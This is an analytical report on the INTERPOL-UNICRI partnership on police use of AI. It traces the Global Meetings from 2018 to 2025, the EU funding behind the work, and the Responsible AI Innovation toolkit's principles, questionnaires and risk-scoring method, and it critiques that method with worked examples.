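# The INTERPOL and UNICRI partnership on artificial intelligence for law enforcement

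## How did INTERPOL and UNICRI come to work together on AI?

Since 2018, INTERPOL (the International Criminal Police Organization) and UNICRI (the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute) have worked together on a programme about police use of artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that recognises faces or translates speech. They have held five conferences, called Global Meetings, written two reports, and published a toolkit to guide police forces in developing, buying and using AI. A follow-up project, AI-POL, works with police in five countries.

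### The two organisations

INTERPOL helps national police forces cooperate. It has 196 member countries, according to INTERPOL's *Together Against Crime* (2025), and offers them shared databases, secure messaging, training and help with investigations. Unlike INTERPOL, UNICRI is part of the United Nations. The UN's Economic and Social Council established it, and it works under a 1989 statute, according to the Tractatenblad's *Host State Agreement* (2017), a treaty between the UN and the Netherlands. UNICRI dates from 1968 and is now based in Turin. It does research and training to help governments improve their policies on crime and justice.

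INTERPOL and UNICRI together produce advice, which police forces are free to ignore. Neither organisation regulates national police. INTERPOL cannot forbid a force to use facial recognition, and UNICRI has no power to inspect the force's system.

Each organisation works through a specialised unit. INTERPOL's is the Innovation Centre in Singapore, which studies new technology for member countries and builds partnerships with police, universities and companies. Its staff look at each technology as a threat in criminal hands, a tool for police and a source of evidence (INTERPOL, 2022).

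UNICRI's unit is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague. It grew out of an AI programme that UNICRI dates to 2014 in one account and to early 2015 in another. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, told the UN General Assembly in September 2016 that a centre was on the way, and on 7 September 2017 she signed the agreement with the Dutch government that established it. UNICRI (2017) wanted the Centre to follow global developments, build an international network and contribute to policy on the risks and benefits of AI, and mentioned health, education and energy alongside crime. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) describes a narrower field of crime prevention, criminal justice and the rule of law.

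Official accounts disagree about when the cooperation began. UNICRI's web page for the current project, *AI-POL*, gives 2017, and a European Union page uses the same sentence. But Anita Hazenberg and Irakli Beridze, who then headed the two units, put the start in early 2018 in their foreword to McCarthy and Eira's *Towards Responsible AI Innovation* (2020), the second joint report. INTERPOL counts from the first Global Meeting in July 2018. The Centre was certainly founded in 2017, but no title in UNICRI's list of its AI events and news from October 2015 to September 2017 mentions INTERPOL. The two may well have talked in 2017, but their first public joint work dates from 2018.

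### The first Global Meeting

*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), INTERPOL and UNICRI's report on the first meeting, gives practical reasons why police wanted help. Investigators were collecting more data than officers could read, and police expected criminals to adopt AI as they had adopted mobile phones and cryptocurrencies. Few forces had AI specialists, and police knew too little about what companies were selling. Forces also duplicated one another's work because they lacked international exchange, and they struggled to put privacy law and ethics into practice. The meeting had a diplomatic motive too, according to the Global Initiative (2018), a research network on organised crime, which described it as an attempt to draw states into a debate on norms for police AI, in a field where policymakers mostly react late.

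The meeting took place in Singapore on 11 and 12 July 2018. Trygve Aandstad of Norway's National Criminal Investigation Service, who had earlier served at INTERPOL, launched the initiative, and Hazenberg and Beridze designed it and moderated the sessions. INTERPOL's press release *Tackling future policing challenges with AI robotics* mentions "some 50 participants from law enforcement in 13 countries and partners" from business and universities. The report's annex lists 47 people from 20 countries, of whom 25 represented law enforcement agencies in 13 countries, 14 came from industry, 5 from universities and 3 from civil society. Only five of the 47 were women, an imbalance the organisers promised to address.

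The 13 countries on the list were Australia, Bahrain, Estonia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Singapore, Sweden, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. No police force from Africa or the Americas took part, and Sweden and the Philippines sent research bodies. The findings therefore cover only what a small and uneven group knew about its own projects and don't represent policing worldwide.

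Each delegation brought a poster on one application, and small groups moved between four stations to discuss them. Companies demonstrated virtual communication tools, facial recognition and software that predicts incidents and plans the response. The Singapore police talked about their patrol robots. In a second session the delegates sorted projects from their own countries by how far each had come:

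| Stage in July 2018 | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 4 | Identifying stolen vehicles; searching seized texts for intelligence |
| Prototype | 9 | Forecasting protests and crime; face recognition; detecting images of child abuse |
| Under evaluation | 11 | Predictive policing; surveillance drones; analysis of voices on telephone calls |
| Approved for use | 2 | Finding legally privileged documents; predicting when and where crime will occur |

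Only two of the 26 entries had reached approved use in 2018, so most of this work was still experimental. Delegates also suggested future uses, including reading a suspect's emotions to predict involvement in a crime, predicting which individuals might become radicalised, and identifying and fining online scammers without human intervention. INTERPOL and UNICRI listed these alongside virtual autopsies and automated paperwork, without commenting on whether any of them would work or be lawful.

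They classified all the applications under four headings: prediction and analysis, recognition, exploration and communication. The scheme ranks systems by their complexity and by how chaotic their surroundings are, so it shows how hard a system is to build but not how much it endangers people's rights. For criminal uses of AI, the report follows a 2018 study by Brundage and colleagues, which separates digital attacks (for example, automated phishing), political attacks (faked video) and physical attacks (armed drones that recognise faces). Police had so far found few of these uses in actual crimes, which the report attributes to a lack of evidence rather than a lack of danger.

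Much of the text encourages police to start using AI. It compares AI to the motor car, noting that police in the early 1900s did not have to understand engines to benefit from them. It then explains machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, in four steps. Officers and data scientists first check whether they can express a decision in numbers. People then label thousands of examples, such as marking past bank transactions as money laundering or not. The software learns from these examples and flags new cases, and experts keep checking its output and retraining it as criminals change their methods.

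According to the ethics chapter, which is about three pages long, AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. Explainable means that human users must be able to understand a system's decisions. This matters more for police software than for a car. A driver can manage without knowing how the engine works, but an officer who acts on a suspicion based on a computer's output may have to justify it in court.

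The recommendations cover research, awareness, meetings, knowledge sharing, and new tools. Delegates wanted someone to clarify the legal and ethical limits on collecting data. They also wanted annual meetings, more pilot projects, and AI tools for the National Central Bureaus, the offices that connect each country's police with INTERPOL. The report advises chiefs of police, among other things, to hire specialists, become a "smart buyer" of commercial products, and test whether an automated analysis would stand up in court. INTERPOL and UNICRI presented the results at UN headquarters in New York in April 2019.

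### From opportunities to safeguards

The second Global Meeting ran from 2 to 4 July 2019, again in Singapore, alongside INTERPOL World, a large policing trade event. Beridze observed that police interest in AI had grown by then and that several states were running pilot projects. Participants spent much of their time on the law, ethics and public acceptance. According to UNICRI (2019), the organisers announced during the meeting that, following feedback from law enforcement, they would explore a set of guiding principles for police AI.

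The report on this meeting came out in May 2020. McCarthy and Eira, both of UNICRI, replaced the four headings of 2018 with four fields of technology. Audio processing includes attempts to infer a speaker's height, weight or age from a recording. Visual processing covers recognising faces, vehicles and movements. Resource optimisation means using past crime data to decide where to send patrols, and natural language processing means automatically reading, sorting and translating text. The classification is again technical, but the report now also describes difficulties in each field. Voice profiling, for instance, was hampered by background noise, overlapping speakers and deliberate disguise, and was some way from being usable in court.

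Four police projects get a closer look:

- In Norway, the Oslo police were testing software that covers faces in surveillance footage with cartoon characters or emoji, so that analysts can search the footage for street fights or vandalism without seeing who the bystanders are.
- The Australian Federal Police were building a "data airlock", a sealed environment in which researchers run their algorithms on seized material, including images of child abuse, without ever having access to it.
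- Germany's Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector was developing a recommender system, like those of online shops, to point investigators to relevant files in large financial cases.
- Japan's police were preparing for the Olympic Games with pilots to identify car models, suspicious payments and suspicious movements, while the police of Kanagawa prefecture worked on predicting the time and place of crimes and accidents.

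Two of these, the Norwegian and the Australian, are meant to protect people from having their faces exposed or from seeing horrific images. The German case shows how a safeguard can become a design problem. Commercial recommenders steer customers towards more purchases, and McCarthy and Eira warn that a police version must supply useful information, not merely encourage more arrests.

Hazenberg and Beridze state in the foreword that nothing in the report endorses any specific use of AI. Their 2019 foreword had no such disclaimer. About eleven pages cover responsible use, with the same four requirements as the first report, but this time the report explains what each means in practice. Fairness requires audits, because removing ethnicity from the data does little if a person's address reveals it. Accountability involves the still unsettled question of whether the developer, manufacturer or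 user is responsible for a mistake. Transparency means that a force must be able to say what the system is for, what data it uses and which decisions it makes alone. Explainability means that an officer should be able to see which factors led to a result, which the report acknowledges is still a technical problem for developers.

They also cite binding law, chiefly the European Union's directive on personal data in law enforcement. By their summary, the directive prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless legislation authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. It always prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data. The directive is a much stronger basis than an appeal to ethics, although it binds only police in the EU.

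The evidence on public acceptance is thinner. McCarthy and Eira cite a French survey of more than 2,000 people, in which confidence in predictive policing rose from 59% to 87% after respondents read a 150-word explanation. They caution against taking this at face value. France had just been through a series of terrorist attacks, and 44% of respondents justified the technology as a way to fight terrorism, which is not its real purpose. A short text from the technology's supporters could raise confidence in the same way whether or not the system deserved it.

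The requests from the police delegates had changed as well. They asked for a statement of principles, guidance on new technology and on whether courts would admit AI evidence, a committee of legal experts, and an external global body that would advise on ethics and help audit systems. INTERPOL and UNICRI responded with a toolkit, which was not among these requests. They said that a toolkit, unlike "guidelines" or "regulations", would stimulate the positive potential of AI while recommending ways to prevent harm. It would be practical, open to the public, and never binding. The report's closing plan of action does not include the external body.

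The partnership did move towards safeguards, but it treated police use of AI as already decided. According to the foreword, the question is no longer whether police should use AI, but how. The 2020 report describes the dangers of tools such as live facial recognition but gives no procedure for concluding that police should not use them at all.

### The later meetings

INTERPOL and UNICRI planned to hold the third Global Meeting in The Hague, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced it online, from 23 to 27 November 2020. More than 600 people from over 80 countries registered and 50 speakers took part, according to UNICRI (2020). Registering for a video conference takes little effort, so the figure is better evidence of curiosity than of commitment, but the meeting did reach far more countries than the first one had. It focused mainly on the toolkit. Security Delta's *Third INTERPOL-UNICRI Global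 Meeting AI for Law Enforcement* (2020) reproduces the invitation, in which the organisers stressed that the potential for harm was as great as the potential for good, above all where police try to automate decisions. They hoped to have the toolkit ready in 2021, but it took until June 2023.

The meetings had been annual until then, but the fourth took place more than three years later, in Singapore from 20 to 22 February 2024. UNICRI (2024) reported more than 120 participants and sessions on governance, public trust, counter-terrorism and "smart cities", where sensors and networks help to run public services. The organisers added the word "responsible" to the meeting's title and released a revised toolkit, along with a web version.

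It was again missing from the title of the fifth meeting, held in Curitiba, Brazil, from 26 to 28 August 2025 under the theme "Advancing Public Safety with AI". (The date on the EU's *Opening Ceremony at the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement* (2026), 15 June 2026, is when the page was posted.) According to INTERPOL's *Innovation Snapshots* (2025), the Innovation Centre's newsletter, more than 200 experts from 42 countries attended, and the programme covered new police applications, crime committed with AI, and how to prepare for both. INTERPOL's Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza, asked everyone present for one concrete commitment, such as a joint pilot project, a training scheme or a partnership with a university or company.

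That short account does not mention human rights. They may still have been discussed, since UNICRI's *5th Global Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Law Enforcement* (2025) had listed policy considerations among the topics, and AI-POL held its first workshop for police leaders alongside the meeting. Even so, the series' public presentation in 2025 looked more like that of 2018 than that of 2020, with an emphasis on practical applications and criminal threats.

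## Who does what, and who pays?

INTERPOL and UNICRI describe most of the programme as joint work, and their announcements rarely say which of them did a particular task. The division of roles given here is therefore partly documented and partly inferred from details such as who signed a contract, hosted an event or trained the officers.

### What each side brings

INTERPOL's main contribution is access to police. In the summer of 2021, its Innovation Centre ran three online training sessions for officers on the basics of AI, its uses in policing and its ethics, and presented the plan for the toolkit at the last one. It also ran an online workspace on AI, which had 109 members from police, universities and companies by March 2022, according to INTERPOL. That is few for an organisation with nearly 200 member countries. The Global Meetings of 2018, 2019 and 2024 took place in Singapore, where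 the Innovation Centre is based, and INTERPOL released the toolkit there at its Police Science Congress on 8 June 2023 (INTERPOL, 2023).

UNICRI's clearest role is as contract holder, because the European Commission's 2021 agreement to fund the toolkit is with UNICRI, not INTERPOL. When UNICRI (2021) announced the agreement, it said it would consult the general public throughout the drafting. It has continued its research on police AI, publishing a report on public perceptions in November 2024 and another on transparency and public trust in April 2026.

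Teams from both INTERPOL and UNICRI wrote the toolkit, and both organisations organised the consultation with human rights experts. No published document makes either one solely responsible for human rights. At the release, Jürgen Stock, then INTERPOL's Secretary General, wanted the move to AI to be lawful and responsible but "most of all useful", while UNICRI's director, Antonia De Meo, stressed research, the rule of law and human rights. The organisations probably differ mainly in emphasis and contacts.

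UNICRI's toolkit page names the INTERPOL Innovation Centre as co-developer of the toolkit, while the June 2023 press release, also on UNICRI's website, names INTERPOL's Responsible AI Lab. Both are correct, because INTERPOL lists the Lab as one of the Centre's four labs, next to those for cyberspace, digital forensics and foresight. An INTERPOL leaflet includes the toolkit in the Lab's work and describes it as still in development, but INTERPOL's March 2022 overview of its AI activities doesn't mention the Lab. INTERPOL therefore probably created the Lab during the toolkit's development.

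### How they made the toolkit

In November 2020, just before the third Global Meeting, INTERPOL and UNICRI held a workshop at which AI experts discussed the purpose, structure and readers of a future toolkit. The workshop led to the Core Group of Experts, which advised on the toolkit and reviewed its contents but did not write it. UNICRI (2021) lists the group's members as law enforcement, industry, academia and civil society, while INTERPOL's overview lists only the first three. The difference matters because civil society groups are the members most likely to speak for the people on whom police use these systems.

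The Core Group met online three times in 2021. On 4 March it discussed examples of police AI that the toolkit might include, and on 9 June it discussed the principles police should follow when using AI. On 14 December it compared these principles with the traditional principles of good policing, some of them centuries old.

The consultation on human rights was a single session, also held online, on 17 November 2021, while the Core Group met every few months. UNICRI describes the participants as experts from non-governmental organisations, and INTERPOL mentions universities as well. They were early enough to influence the text, because the first full draft was a year away. Neither organisation names the participants or records what they asked for in its account, so outsiders can't use these accounts to check how far the toolkit followed their advice.

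A factsheet by UNICRI and INTERPOL (2023), issued four months before the release, lays out the rest of the process:

- The two teams drafted the text in-house, and external experts reviewed it.
- Members of the public could raise their worries in a separate "public concerns process".
- Police representatives and a group of experts validated the contents.
- INTERPOL would test the toolkit in an operational setting, and police agencies from several countries would then do the same.

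The factsheet set out a plan to publish version 1.0 of the toolkit in June 2023, followed by a version 2.0 "tested by national law enforcement agencies". Only version 2.0 is described this way, which suggests that version 1.0 came out before national forces had finished testing it. In 2021, however, UNICRI had mentioned police testing as the step after expert validation and had not mentioned publishing first. The factsheet is a plan, so it does not show what testing took place. In *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024), its announcement of the second version, INTERPOL attributes the changes to extensive consultation.

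### Where the money comes from

UNICRI has no guaranteed income. In UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025), a statement to the UN's Economic and Social Council, it calls itself "an exclusively voluntary funded entity", which means that it depends on what governments and other donors choose to give. Four sources of support bear on the work with INTERPOL, and the official announcements give few amounts:

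| Source of support | When | Purpose | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Municipality of The Hague | From 2017 | Founding and supporting the Centre | Not given |
| 1QBit, a Canadian software company | By 2019 | Supporting the Centre | Not given |
| European Commission, home affairs department (DG HOME) | Autumn 2021 | Developing the toolkit and introducing it to police | Not given |
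| European Commission, Service for Foreign Policy Instruments | November 2024 | AI-POL | EUR 6.5 million, shared with another project |

**The Netherlands.** UNICRI credits the ministry and the city with supporting the establishment of the Centre. At the Centre's formal launch at the Peace Palace in July 2019, nearly two years after its founding, UNICRI (2019) thanked both again, along with 1QBit, which it called a strategic partner. The 2017 host state agreement in the Tractatenblad exempts the Centre from most taxes, but its articles on the Centre's finances do not provide for a grant. The foreign minister, Zijlstra (2017), told the Dutch parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* that the treaty did not need its approval. The letter mentions no costs.

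The only recorded Dutch support for the joint work itself was for the presentation at UN headquarters in April 2019. INTERPOL says the Dutch, Georgian and Emirati missions to the UN supported it, but does not specify whether they gave money. The Netherlands may also have helped indirectly by paying for the Centre, whose staff worked on the toolkit.

UNICRI announced its agreement with DG HOME on 1 November 2021, and the partners held a kick-off meeting later that month. In a contribution agreement such as this one, the Commission entrusts part of its budget to an outside body, often an international organisation, after assessing that body's financial systems. In its two announcements, UNICRI did not give the sum or explain how INTERPOL paid for its share of the work. Because UNICRI signed the agreement, INTERPOL must have either received money through UNICRI or used other funds.

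A likely source of the sum is the Internal Security Fund, which DG HOME uses for work against crime and terrorism. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 26.11.2021* (2021) sets aside up to EUR 163.4 million from part of this fund for 2021 and 2022. Of this, EUR 7.8 million is for projects that outside bodies run on the Commission's behalf. The decision names a migration policy centre and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime for these projects, but not UNICRI. The Commission also adopted it more than three weeks after UNICRI announced its agreement, so the toolkit money may well come from an earlier programme.

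In November 2024 Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador to the UN, announced EUR 6.5 million for the second phases of two projects, AI-POL and CT TECH+. In CT TECH+, INTERPOL and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism help states counter terrorists' use of new technology. This brought the EU's total support for the two projects since 2022 to EUR 12 million, according to *Remarks by Ambassador Lambrinidis at UN Side Event*.

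These figures come from a copy of the speech on a website other than the EU's official one. The copy looks genuine because a joint press release, the United Nations' *From Emerging Tech to Responsible AI* (2024), quotes two of its sentences word for word. But the release includes no sums of money, so it doesn't confirm the figures.

The speech, the press release and the EU and UNICRI project pages contain no separate figure for AI-POL. Splitting the EUR 6.5 million in half would be a guess, since the two projects may differ greatly in size. It is also unclear how UNICRI and INTERPOL divide the AI-POL money. INTERPOL takes part in both projects and UNICRI only in AI-POL.

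The speech allows a rough estimate for the earlier period. Subtracting EUR 6.5 million from EUR 12 million leaves EUR 5.5 million for the first phases of both projects. If this includes the toolkit grant, the grant must have been less than EUR 5.5 million, because the counter-terrorism project received part of the money. This upper limit is uncertain because UNICRI signed its agreement in 2021 and the ambassador counted from 2022.

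### From home affairs to foreign policy

The two EU grants come from departments with different tasks. The Internal Security Fund exists to "contribute to ensuring a high level of security in the Union". The Service for Foreign Policy Instruments pays for the EU's work with the rest of the world, and AI-POL belongs to its Global Threats programme.

DG HOME's first grant paid for a toolkit for police worldwide, which any force can download. The toolkit's intended readers have not changed, but the second grant pays for workshops and advice for police in five selected countries. Those forces are now the main beneficiaries, and police in EU states benefit only indirectly, for example if their foreign partners handle data and evidence more carefully. EU home affairs money often goes abroad. The Commission's 2021 decision, for instance, supports a process against migrant smuggling in Africa, on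 the view that security inside the EU depends partly on security elsewhere.

Lambrinidis used the same speech to promote the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, so AI-POL is probably also meant partly to spread European ideas about regulating the technology. Counter-terrorism is more prominent in AI-POL than it was in the 2021 announcements of the toolkit. UNICRI and INTERPOL are to run workshops on responsible AI for counter-terrorism officials, and UNICRI plans a guidance document on the subject. The partners had already put counter-terrorism on the programme of their Global Meeting in February 2024, nine months before AI-POL began, though the new funder may have encouraged the greater emphasis.

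### Continuity and independence

The toolkit's history suggests that progress depends on grants. The organisers had hoped to have it ready in 2021, but the EU funding agreement came only in November of that year, and the partners then planned a first draft for the end of 2022. A year of expert meetings had produced a framework but no draft, though the pandemic may explain part of the delay.

AI-POL will run until about November 2027, and nobody has announced what follows it. This is a problem for the toolkit, which INTERPOL promised to update regularly, because AI changes quickly and an old guide can mislead. The EU's list of AI-POL activities includes training and help with national strategies, but not a new edition of the toolkit or the certification for police agencies that UNICRI and INTERPOL promised in their factsheet.

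INTERPOL could continue the work by itself. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*, it calls the toolkit and the Responsible AI Lab the basis for all its future AI activities. But in its leaflet, the Lab asks police agencies to lend it staff and other resources, so it too relies on outside help. According to INTERPOL, the Innovation Centre's three priorities for 2026 are digital forensics, drones, and the risks of AI and synthetic media such as faked video. Responsible use of AI by police is not among them, though work on it may continue as routine.

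UNICRI's independence has some formal protection. UNICRI says it is an autonomous institute and that a Board of Trustees sets its strategic direction. The host state agreement bars Dutch officials from entering the Centre's premises on official duty without its consent, except in an emergency. It also lets the Centre raise money freely, though fundraising inside the Netherlands needs the approval of the Dutch authorities. The agreement makes the Centre's archives inviolable and shields its funds from legal action. These terms protect the Centre from pressure by its host, but they also leave outsiders largely dependent on what the Centre and its donors choose to publish about the donations.

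There is no public evidence that a donor changed the text of the toolkit. Donors have a less visible influence because they decide which projects exist. The EU has paid for guidance, training and public outreach, all of which help police adopt AI more carefully. INTERPOL states on its toolkit page that it "embraces and encourages the use of AI in law enforcement work". Neither EU project includes the external ethics body that police delegates requested in 2019.

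## What does the toolkit ask a police force to do?

With the toolkit, a police force can work from general principles to a decision about one particular system, such as facial recognition software. The toolkit consists of seven documents, plus a README file that explains how to use them. UNICRI sorts them into guidance, practical tools and supporting material. All seven are by INTERPOL and UNICRI, and the current versions date from 2024:

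- *Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation* explains basic terms, common police uses of AI and the reasons for caution.
- *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* defines the five core principles.
- *Organizational Roadmap* tells police chiefs what culture, staff and procedures a force needs.
- *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* helps the same leaders judge how well prepared their force is.
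- *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* contains exercises for the team in charge of an AI project.
- *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* is for the same team, which uses it to score possible harms.
- *Technical Reference Book* gives background on data, algorithms and performance.

There is no compulsory order, but the instructions in the documents suggest one. Police leaders start with the introduction, the principles, the roadmap and the readiness questionnaire. Once the force has a specific project in mind, the project team works through the planning exercises in the workbook, uses the answers to complete the risk questionnaire, and then returns to the workbook to plan its response to the risks. In the main text of the roadmap, INTERPOL and UNICRI put the risk assessment in the planning stage "or as early as possible". The roadmap's twelve-step guide to writing an AI strategy could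 mislead a force about this timing, because it mentions the risk questionnaire only in step nine, on monitoring.

According to INTERPOL, the main changes in the February 2024 revision were more recommendations on governance and ethics, fuller guidance on AI strategies, new examples and case studies, and updates on law and technology. The examples are especially useful in the risk questionnaire, where a list of possible harms accompanies each pair of questions. INTERPOL mentions no change to the core principles or the scoring method in its summary. The first edition of INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) already treated the principles as the foundation of the whole toolkit. In 2025 the partners corrected what they called minor errors in the two questionnaires.

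### The five principles

Each core principle comes with instrumental principles, which are more specific aims that help a force to achieve it.

| Core principle | What it requires of police | Instrumental principles |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow the law, including human rights law | Legitimacy, necessity and proportionality |
| Minimization of harm | Prevent, remove or reduce harm to people and communities | Robustness and safety; accuracy; human and environmental well-being; efficiency |
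| Human autonomy | Protect people's ability to govern their own lives and decisions | Human control and oversight; human agency; privacy; transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Treat people justly and without discrimination | Equality and non-discrimination; protection of vulnerable groups; diversity and accessibility; contestability and redress |
| Good governance | Set up policies and structures that support the other four | Traceability and auditability; accountability |

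Lawfulness underpins all the other principles. The second principle is "minimization of harm" rather than "do no harm" because INTERPOL and UNICRI accept that harm can sometimes be justified.

Instrumental principles can conflict. For example, the most accurate software for analysing images and speech is often too complex for anyone to explain fully. If a force can't satisfy one instrumental principle, it may rely on others, as long as it still protects every core principle. INTERPOL and UNICRI don't say how much accuracy would make up for a given loss of explainability, so each force has to decide for itself.

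INTERPOL and UNICRI generally advise against systems that make decisions about the real world and act on them without human supervision. They want police to tell the public which kinds of AI they use, but not details that would help criminals. They would also limit AI-enhanced surveillance to cases where police have sufficient suspicion of a crime and no less intrusive way to get similar information. This limit is hard to reconcile with one of their examples, a camera system at an airport or station that compares every passer-by with a list of wanted or missing people. The system deletes or anonymises the faces that don't match, but only after scanning people whom nobody suspects.

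### A legal test in five steps

INTERPOL and UNICRI illustrate lawfulness with an imaginary police unit that investigates child sexual abuse. The unit wants to buy software that scans the messages on seized devices and flags conversations that may contain evidence. Before buying it, the unit goes through five steps:

1. It identifies the human rights at stake. The software will probably intrude on the privacy of the suspect and of everyone who exchanged messages with the suspect, including the victims.
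2. It looks for a legal basis for the intrusion. If the law provides no clear basis, the unit should not buy or use the software.
3. It checks whether its goal is legitimate. Protecting more children and catching more offenders is a legitimate goal, but merely trying out the software in the field is not.
4. It asks whether the intrusion is necessary for that goal, and asks again while the software is in use. When the investigation closes, officers should stop scanning the devices.
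5. It judges whether the intrusion is proportionate. The unit looks for a less intrusive alternative, such as a rival product with better privacy protection, and then weighs the remaining harm against the goal. If the software stored the names of suspects and children insecurely, using it might do more harm than not using it.

Unlike the 2020 report, this test can lead a police force to decide against using a tool, and its second and third steps give fairly clear reasons to do so.

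The fourth step is a weaker test than it appears. INTERPOL and UNICRI define an intrusion as necessary only if police can't reach their goal without it. But in the example, part of the goal is to make investigations faster and more effective, so software that reads messages faster than officers do will nearly always seem necessary. Under a stricter version, investigators would have to consider whether they could protect the same children without the software, for example with more staff.

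### Is the force ready?

The readiness questionnaire is a self-assessment for police chiefs and senior managers. It has 18 statements on culture, 21 on people and expertise, and 18 on processes. Respondents give each statement a score from 0 (untrue or don't know) to 4 (very true), and the total for each component places the force on one of five levels:

| Level | Typical situation | Culture (max. 72) | People and expertise (max. 84) | Processes (max. 72) |
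|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no experience with AI | 0–14 | 0–17 | 0–14 |
| 2 | Exploring AI and drafting ethical guidance for selected uses | 15–29 | 18–34 | 15–29 |
| 3 | Introducing systems after a pilot, with more formal procedures | 30–43 | 35–51 | 30–43 |
| 4 | Moving to complex uses such as surveillance and facial recognition | 44–58 | 52–68 | 44–58 |
| 5 | Using AI widely, with robust safeguards across the force | 59–72 | 69–84 | 59–72 |

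Each level comes with advice. At level 1, for instance, the advice is to write an AI strategy and train staff in ethics and human rights. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that at least two people complete the questionnaire separately and that the force keep the more conservative result, which helps guard against flattering answers.

The levels are less convincing. Their descriptions combine how much AI a force uses with how carefully the force uses it, so a cautious force that has decided against facial recognition doesn't fit the upper levels well. The scorecard has a space for an overall total but no ranges for converting that total into a level. A force with 60 points for culture, 50 for people and 20 for processes would be at levels 5, 3 and 2, with no rule for combining them.

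A force can also earn many points without having done anything. Seven of the culture statements say only that the force understands, is aware of or is familiar with something, such as the risks of AI. A force that gave itself 4 for each of these and 0 for the other eleven would score 28, near the top of level 2.

### The workbook

The workbook has 20 exercises: seven for planning, five for design and development, four for procurement, and four for use and monitoring. A force skips the design exercises if it buys a finished product, or the procurement exercises if it builds its own.

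The first exercise in every stage is a long list of questions on the five principles, and the second is about stakeholders, from the officers who will use the system to the communities it may affect. In the other planning exercises, the team compares the force's current performance with the performance it wants, lists the expected benefits, decides whether to build or buy, considers who might misuse the system, and plans how to respond to the risks. INTERPOL and UNICRI repeatedly prompt the team to consider solutions without AI. They also say a force should end a project that turns out not to work, no matter how much it has already spent.

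Later exercises are more technical. Developers check where their data came from and whether it represents the population, and they record the results of laboratory and field tests. INTERPOL and UNICRI warn that giving images of child abuse to an outside developer would be a crime in many countries. The Australian police wanted to solve this problem with their data airlock. Buyers ask vendors for evidence of accuracy across demographic groups and check whether trade secrets or contract terms would prevent an audit.

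At the end of the exercise on principles, the team writes down whether the project fulfils each of the five principles "sufficiently", and why. A manager then ticks "proceed", "do not proceed" or "take steps to improve", and signs, which creates a record of who approved the system. But the workbook does not define "sufficiently", and people outside the original team are expected to write the conclusions only "if possible".

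### How the risk questionnaire works

The risk questionnaire has six steps. First, the team gathers what it needs, including the results of the workbook exercises and a human rights impact assessment, which is a separate study of how the system could affect people's rights. It also decides what period the assessment will cover.

In the second step, the team answers 24 pairs of questions. One pair is about lawfulness, six are about harm, eight about human autonomy and nine about fairness. In each pair, the team rates how likely a problem is, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and how serious its impact would be, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic). It multiplies the two numbers:

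risk score = likelihood × impact

The third step is to find the risk level. The bands skip 7, 13 and 14 because no two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to give those numbers.

| Score | Level | What the force should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Low | Manage the risk and reduce it where possible |
| 4–6 | Medium | Manage it more actively and plan to reduce it |
| 8–12 | High | Act immediately, with robust measures |
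| 15–25 | Extreme | Act urgently, which may mean redesigning or abandoning the system |

In the fourth step, the team reports the results to the "risk owner", the person or group in the force with the authority to act on them. The risk owner then chooses a response. The options include accepting the risk, reducing it, avoiding it by giving up the system, monitoring it and commissioning an outside audit. INTERPOL and UNICRI say that a force should accept only low risks and take measures that bring medium, high and extreme risks down to low. In the sixth step, the team repeats the questionnaire after these measures are taken and periodically while the system is in use.

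### An example with numbers

Suppose a force wants to use face-matching software to identify suspects. The fourth pair of questions covers harm from inaccurate results, including wrongful arrest. The toolkit's introduction mentions one such case, in which an innocent person from an ethnic minority was arrested in 2018 after a false match in a theft investigation.

The team rates a wrongful arrest as possible (3) and its impact as severe (4). The score is 3 × 4 = 12, a high risk, so the force has to reduce the risk. It can use clearer images, since some systems are more than 99% accurate in ideal conditions but less than 80% with poor pictures. It can also raise the threshold at which the software reports a match, though the software will then miss more real matches. And it can have trained face examiners check every result, as INTERPOL and UNICRI advise.

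If these measures make a wrongful arrest very unlikely (1), the score becomes 1 × 4 = 4, which is still a medium risk. The likelihood can't go any lower because the scale starts at 1.

The same is true of every severe or catastrophic harm:

| Impact | Lowest possible score | Likelihood at which the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Insignificant | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 Limited | 2 | 1 only |
| 3 Moderate | 3 | 1 only |
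| 4 Severe | 4 | Never |
| 5 Catastrophic | 5 | Never |

To bring the risk down to low, the force would have to reduce the impact, because checks by examiners make a wrongful arrest rarer but no less serious for the person arrested. The force could use the software only to compare visitors' faces with their identity cards, where a mistake would usually cause a delay. The team might rate that impact as limited (2), for a score of 2, but the force would have given up the use it wanted the software for.

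Taken literally, the rule therefore forbids face matching in criminal investigations for any force that considers wrongful arrest severe. It would also forbid many other important police uses of AI, however rare the errors. INTERPOL and UNICRI probably don't intend this. They say facial recognition offers considerable opportunities, and they advise forces to manage medium risks more actively, not to abandon the system. Most forces will probably treat the low level as a target. The toolkit would be clearer if it explained what a force should do about a severe but very rare harm that it can't reduce any further.

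### How reliable are the scores?

The scores are judgements by the people in charge of the project, who may want it to go ahead. They can consult others, and the question on lawfulness requires legal experts, but no second team has to score the risks independently. Much less depends on the readiness questionnaire, yet it has the rule about two respondents.

A small change in judgement can change the outcome, even when the software and its error rate stay the same. The questionnaire defines a moderate harm as one people can recover from fairly easily, and a severe harm as one from which recovery may be difficult or slow. A team that considered a short wrongful detention moderate would score it 1 × 3 = 3 after the improvements, and the force could accept it.

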